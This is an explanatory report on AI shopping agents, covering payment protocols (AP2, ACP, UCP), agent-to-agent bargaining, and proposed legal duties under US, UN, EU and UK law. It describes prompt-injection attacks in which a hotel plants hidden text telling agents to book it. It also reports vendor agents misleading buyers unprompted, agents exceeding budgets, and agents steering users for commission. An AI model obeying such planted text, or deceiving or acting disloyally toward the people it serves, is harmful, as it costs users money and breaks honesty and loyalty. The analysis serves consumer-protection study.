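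AP2's sample purchase closely matches the hotel example. The open mandate sets a maximum of $200, the shoes cost $199, and the payment passes. The check works as intended, but it doesn't show whether the shop would have accepted $150.

AP2 partly protects the traveller's price limit by putting it in the Payment Mandate, which the hotel doesn't normally receive. The hotel also sees only the part of the Checkout Mandate that applies to it, and dummy entries can hide how many other hotels the traveller was considering. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a hotel that processes its own payments could see the $200 limit. By then it would have signed the price for this booking, but it could use the limit the next time she books.

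None of the three main protocols appears to include a bargaining step. AP2's designers expect agents to negotiate prices, but they leave the shopping conversation to other standards. One of these is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Meta created with the payments company Stripe, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. In OpenAI's ACP documentation, an agent opens a checkout by sending a list of items and, if available, the buyer's details and address. This message has no field for a proposed price. The merchant replies with the authoritative total, and the payment token carries a maximum charge and an expiry date.

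That documentation describes a checkout inside ChatGPT. Josef (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* that OpenAI has since moved towards checkouts that merchants control, where merchants would also control the price.

In UCP's documentation, "negotiation" means working out which software features both sides support. Its examples include search, shopping carts, checkout and discounts, but not offers or counter-offers. An agent can submit a discount code, which the business accepts or rejects. Checkout supports dynamic pricing, which lets a seller vary its price, but the buyer's agent has no standard way to propose a different price.

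Agents could still bargain in ordinary messages and use these protocols to complete the deal. For example, a hotel's agent could agree to $160 in chat and send the traveller's agent a code for $60 off the $220 list price. UCP's backers include Hilton, Marriott and Booking.com, and according to its documentation, detailed specifications for lodging are coming. Google describes the lodging version as a way to make direct, instant reservations, so hotels may see it mainly as a faster way to sell at prices they set.

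Payment protections are also weakest during the conversation before the deal. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) points out that AP2's signatures protect transaction data after signing, but not the messages and outside information that shape the deal beforehand. No complete public AP2 system was available to test, so the study used a purpose-built one to demonstrate attacks covering eight high-risk threats. If a planted instruction leads the traveller's agent to choose a bad hotel at $199, the payment can still satisfy every condition she signed.

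The same gap limits AP2's value as a record. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what the traveller authorised, what the hotel agreed to supply and how much she paid, but not whether the hotel's agent lied about its minimum price. A log of the whole conversation could show what the hotel's agent said, but it would also give the hotel a detailed record of how her agent bargains. Who must keep such logs and who is liable for a bad deal are legal questions.

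### Open access and closed platforms

In *The Agentic Economy* (2025), Rothschild and colleagues argue that the largest changes will come when buyers' and sellers' agents can deal with each other directly. Bansal and colleagues, whose team includes Rothschild, give the example of a business that may not list every version of its product online, and whose customers rarely phone to ask. Two agents could go through the options with little effort and find one that suits both sides. Bansal and colleagues also cite *The Agentic Economy* in arguing that a market's design must prevent "walled gardens", closed platforms that control which agents can meet. In their simulated market, any agent can find and contact any other.

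Open access would also bring in more bidders, but that lowers prices only if agents compare the offers they get, and the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* rarely did.

Sellers don't need to exclude outside agents altogether to address practical worries such as Muse's repeated reservations of luxury items. A marketplace could limit reservations or charge for them.

A shared standard makes open access technically easy but doesn't require it. UCP allows an agent to approach any participating business without registering first, but AP2 lets merchants deal only with agents they trust. UCP's documentation lists Amazon among the companies that helped develop the standard, yet Amazon blocked Muse from its shop.

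## Legal duties proposed for those who supply and use agents

If an agent makes a bad deal despite the safeguards, the person who used it bears the loss under most existing law. Lawyers and law-reform bodies have proposed moving some of the loss to companies that supply agents and to sellers that trick agents.

### Do I have to honour my agent's deal?

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to spend at most $500 on a weekend package, and it agrees with the hotel's agent on $900. In most of the United States, the two programs can make a valid contract without her. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template for state law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. In the Massachusetts version, *Section 14* (Massachusetts General Court) lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or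 reviewed" what they did.

The Act's rule on mistakes probably wouldn't help her. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, a person can sometimes get out of an automated transaction they entered by mistake, such as ordering ten rooms on a hotel's website instead of one. But the traveller gave the right instruction and her software didn't follow it. Even if she had typed $5,000 by accident, she would have made the mistake with her own agent, not the hotel's. She would have to rely on general contract law, where a mistake is a better defence if the other side knew about it.

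The United Nations' trade-law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). It is a template with no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the $900 deal counts as the traveller's because she used the agent to make it, unless she and the hotel had agreed on another rule. An unexpected result does not by itself change this.

Countries can add an optional Article 8, which would stop the hotel from relying on the deal if the traveller could not reasonably have expected the $900 price and the hotel knew, or had good reason to know, that she didn't expect it. Her $500 instruction is strong evidence of what she expected. But the test is what she could reasonably have expected, so her case might be weaker if her agent was known to exceed budgets in a tenth of negotiations, as one small model did in the simulated purchases.

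The requirement about the hotel's knowledge conflicts with good bargaining. The hotel should have realised at $900 that something was wrong if her agent had mentioned the $500 limit, but it had no reason to suspect a mistake if the agent kept the limit secret. A signed payment mandate should stop the payment, but it wouldn't normally reveal her limit to the hotel either. She would have a stronger case if the hotel had planted an instruction to ignore budgets, because it could hardly deny knowing about that.

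Model rules from the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, would give her more protection. ELI's members adopted the rules, which cover consumers' agents, in April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main ones. Article 6 requires suppliers to let users confirm a deal or object to it, though users can opt out. Article 22 limits when an agent's actions bind a consumer if they depart from what she could reasonably expect. A $900 deal on a $500 instruction looks like such a case.

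Releasing the traveller may leave an innocent hotel with the loss. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders. The hotel may have turned other guests away, and it had no control over the traveller's choice of agent.

The traveller could instead seek compensation from the company that supplied her agent. UNCITRAL leaves such claims to other laws. The European Law Institute's 2023 *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, a forerunner of the model rules, treats a decision outside the agent's expected range as a defect in the service, for which the supplier is liable. If the package is worth $500 to her, she has lost $400. That loss could be difficult to prove, since nobody else can observe what the package is worth to her.

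She may also be able to cancel. EU law gives consumers a right to withdraw from many online purchases, usually within 14 days, but hotel bookings for particular dates are an exception. The chance to object before the deal becomes binding therefore matters more for a hotel room than for a pair of shoes. In its interim report, the European Law Institute suggests notifying the consumer and giving her a short time to respond. If she doesn't respond in time, the contract stands.

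A European consumer could lose some legal protection by having an agent haggle. EU rules against unfair contract terms don't apply to terms that the parties negotiated individually. If the traveller's agent bargained over a cancellation clause and accepted a bad one, the hotel could argue that she can no longer challenge it. The European Law Institute proposes letting courts review such terms anyway, taking into account that an agent negotiated them.

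### Whom must the agent serve?

A human agent has a common-law duty of loyalty, which *Governing AI Agents* describes as a duty to act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the job. An estate agent who secretly took money from the other side would breach it. Software can't owe a duty because it has no legal personality, so proposals for loyal AI agents have to place obligations on the companies that build or supply them.

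*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes loyalty from helpfulness, and cites a shopping service called Daydream that receives a 20% commission on sales. Suppose one hotel offers a suitable room for $160 and pays no commission, while another charges $190 and pays 20%. An agent that books the second room has helped the traveller by finding her a room within her budget, but it has not been loyal, because she has paid $30 more than necessary and the agent's supplier has earned $38.

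A supplier's rules can also conflict with loyalty when no commission is involved. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models, in which a model declines to give information about a competitor's product. The paper recommends training agents to be loyal to their users except where that would break the law. The exception matters in bargaining because a loyal agent might invent a rival's quote to get its user a discount. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) also proposes designing conversational agents as fiduciaries, who must legally put someone else's interests before their own.

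Some disloyal conduct is already illegal if the supplier lies about it. The European Law Institute gives the example of a supplier that advertises its agent as independent but steers users to the sellers that pay the highest commission. The supplier would probably be breaking the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and users could claim compensation. In the UK, comparison services must disclose how they rank offers and what links they have to suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026).

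In its interim report, the European Law Institute considered two remedies for the conflict of interest in agents that serve both buyer and seller. The supplier could disclose the conflict, or the law could require each agent to assist only one side. The second remedy would remove the conflict, but it might also prevent a marketplace such as Amazon from supplying a shopping agent for its own site. Article 12 of the final model rules addresses conflicts of interest.

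Disclosure is cheaper, but it may do little for the buyer. Pichonnaz and Wiewiórowska-Domagalska (2025), in *Increasing Competitiveness through a Revised Information Model*, cite a 2021 report in which German government advisers found that information has a limited effect on consumers online. Even if the traveller were told that the hotel pays a 20% commission, she wouldn't know from this that she could have had a room for $160.

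Article 15 of the model rules requires a supplier to warn users if it learns that a trading partner is causing problems. Such a warning might have helped the customers in the simulated repair market, whose agents kept returning to sellers that had cheated them.

An agent's users can also have conflicting interests. The European Law Institute describes a property platform whose agent finds flats for many people at once. The agent could try to get each person the best available flat, or it could balance everyone's wishes. If most people want an upper floor, balancing would send everyone who said they didn't mind to the first floor. A travel agent program would face the same problem if 50 users wanted the last ten good rooms, and a duty of loyalty to each of them wouldn't settle who should get the rooms. The Institute proposes requiring suppliers to disclose how their agents set such priorities.

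### May a hotel's agent trick mine?

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, states that a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. Lewis Silkin explains that the business is as responsible as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This matters because vendor agents in several experiments misled buyers without being instructed to.

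The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but the consumer law it explains is. Fines for breaking that law can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* (2026).

It is less clear whether a business breaks the law when it deceives only a consumer's software. Under the EU directive, a practice is generally unfair if it distorts the average consumer's ability to make an informed decision. That consumer is a person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Such a person might never see an instruction planted in a hotel's description, and would probably recognise it as odd if she did.

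The European Law Institute argues that consumer law should apply to a purchase in the same way whether or not the buyer used an agent. If a trick played on software is equivalent to one the directive already bans, the ban should cover it. Otherwise, a court would have to judge it under the directive's general tests. The table applies this approach to tactics from the experiments, and its last column is an inference, not a summary of court decisions.

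| What the hotel or its agent does | Would it mislead a person? | Likely position under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that three other guests want the room | Yes | Unfair |
| Leaves a compulsory $40 fee out of the quote | Yes | Unfair |
| Falsely claims that $190 is its minimum price | Perhaps, though hagglers expect some bluffing | Uncertain |
| Hides text telling agents to book this hotel | No | Uncertain |
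| Replies within a second because agents take the first offer | No | Probably allowed |

A court could still find the hidden text unfair. The European Law Institute suggests that a consumer makes her informed decision when she chooses to act through an agent and sets its criteria. A hotel that overrides those criteria arguably defeats that decision. But the Institute says new legislation may be needed to deal with deliberate manipulation of agents, and suggests requiring suppliers to build in defences against planted instructions.

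In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its test for deception, like the EU's, concerns what would mislead a reasonable consumer. Its test for unfairness may suit planted instructions better, because it covers practices that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A traveller can't reasonably avoid harm from an instruction she never sees. Even at $30 per booking, that harm could be substantial if the same text diverted thousands of bookings.

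The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could settle some of these questions. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), by the consumer federation BEUC, cites the Commission's 2024 finding that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission also found that it was very unclear how consumer law applies to these practices. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on Digital Fairness* shows that the Commission's later consultation asked about adapting the concept of the average consumer. A definition that included a consumer's software would make the hidden-text case much easier. But the think tank CERRE's recommendations for the Act, *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), favour simplifying the existing rules and filling gaps in them.

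Even a clear ban would be hard for one buyer to enforce. She may never learn that the hotel deceived her agent, and if her agent is capable enough to find a fee the hotel left out, she has no loss to recover. The European Law Institute points out that regulators could still punish the hotel, which would also protect buyers with less careful agents.

Its proposals would also require both buyers' and sellers' agents to identify themselves as software. This would address Amazon's complaint that Muse shopped anonymously. But a dishonest seller would then know when to use tricks that work only on software.

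Tricks by consumers have received less attention. In its interim report, the European Law Institute said that EU law had barely addressed consumers who manipulate traders digitally. Fraud law presumably covers forged documents, but a hotel's legal position is less clear if a customer's agent pleaded and bluffed until the hotel's agent gave in.

### Must the law protect people with weaker agents?

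Consumer law already assumes that buyers know less than sellers and have less bargaining power. It protects people because they are consumers, however skilled they are. As the European Law Institute notes, the EU's highest court has held that a knowledgeable consumer is still a consumer. The traveller would therefore have the same rights whether her agent was the best on the market or the worst. Twigg-Flesner (2025), in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, asks whether lawmakers should reconsider the assumption that consumers are at a disadvantage.

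EU law sets a loose minimum standard for the agent itself, because it requires a digital service to perform as well as a consumer can reasonably expect. An agent that spends $900 when told to spend no more than $500 probably fails that standard. One that pays $195 for a room it could have booked for $150 may fail too, but to show it the buyer would need to know what other agents achieve, and people rarely notice when a weak agent loses them money.

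Published performance tests could supply that evidence. A regulator would first have to choose the opponents, and that choice could affect which agent ranked first, since every agent in the 2022 negotiation league did so against some group of opponents. A standard opponent, like the program in *TERMS-Bench*, would make scores comparable, but suppliers could then train their agents to beat that program without making them better at bargaining with real hotels.

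A stricter minimum would be easier to set for errors than for prices. Tests can measure how often an agent exceeds its user's budget or reveals it to the other side, and a regulator could ban agents that do so too often. But a regulator can't sensibly require every agent to win 60% of the surplus, because two agents bargaining with each other can't both get 60%.

A government or consumer group could also offer a public-interest agent that took no commissions. This would help people who can't afford a good commercial agent, and it would give everyone else something to compare theirs with. But the public would have to pay to keep it as capable as the models that hotel chains use. If millions of people used the same agent, sellers would also have a strong reason to look for its weaknesses.

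All these measures cost money, which would burden small suppliers most. If testing cost $1 million, it would add $1 per user for a company with a million users and $100 for one with 10,000. Buyers could then have fewer agents to choose from. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* already describes a concern that a few large companies could favour their own agents or shut out rivals. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* partly addresses this by scaling businesses' obligations to their size. But Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned at the institute's webinar that some of the model rules may go too far and hold back innovation.

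People have also differed in how well they bargain, and the law doesn't compensate a car buyer for haggling badly. This is a good reason not to guarantee equal results, but a weaker objection to testing agents. A car buyer usually knows whether she is a timid negotiator but has no way to judge her agent, and a flaw in a popular agent would affect all its users at once.

Access to sellers is another source of inequality. The European Law Institute proposes a right to use an agent, under which sellers generally couldn't block agents or treat people who use them differently. Sellers could still object for good reason, such as traffic that overwhelms a website. Amazon would have to justify blocking Muse under such a rule. But a hotel that had to admit the traveller's agent could still refuse to bargain with it.

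The main rules in force on personalised prices require sellers to disclose the practice but do not require them to treat consumers equally. EU sellers must tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. New York began requiring a similar notice in November 2025 for prices that an algorithm sets using personal data. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that companies could use details such as a person's location and browsing history to set individual prices.

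Buyers may learn little from such notices once agents negotiate prices. A vendor agent that adjusts its offers to each buyer might have to attach a notice to every price, whether the buyer got a bargain or paid too much. A ban on personalised prices would go further, but the pricing experiment Xie cites suggests it could raise prices for most customers.

The Commission's consultation also raised the idea of non-personalised offers. If the hotel had to show the traveller's agent the ordinary price it offers everyone, the traveller could refuse a personalised price of $190 when the ordinary price was $160. The hotel might respond by raising the ordinary price to $250 and giving almost everyone a discount.
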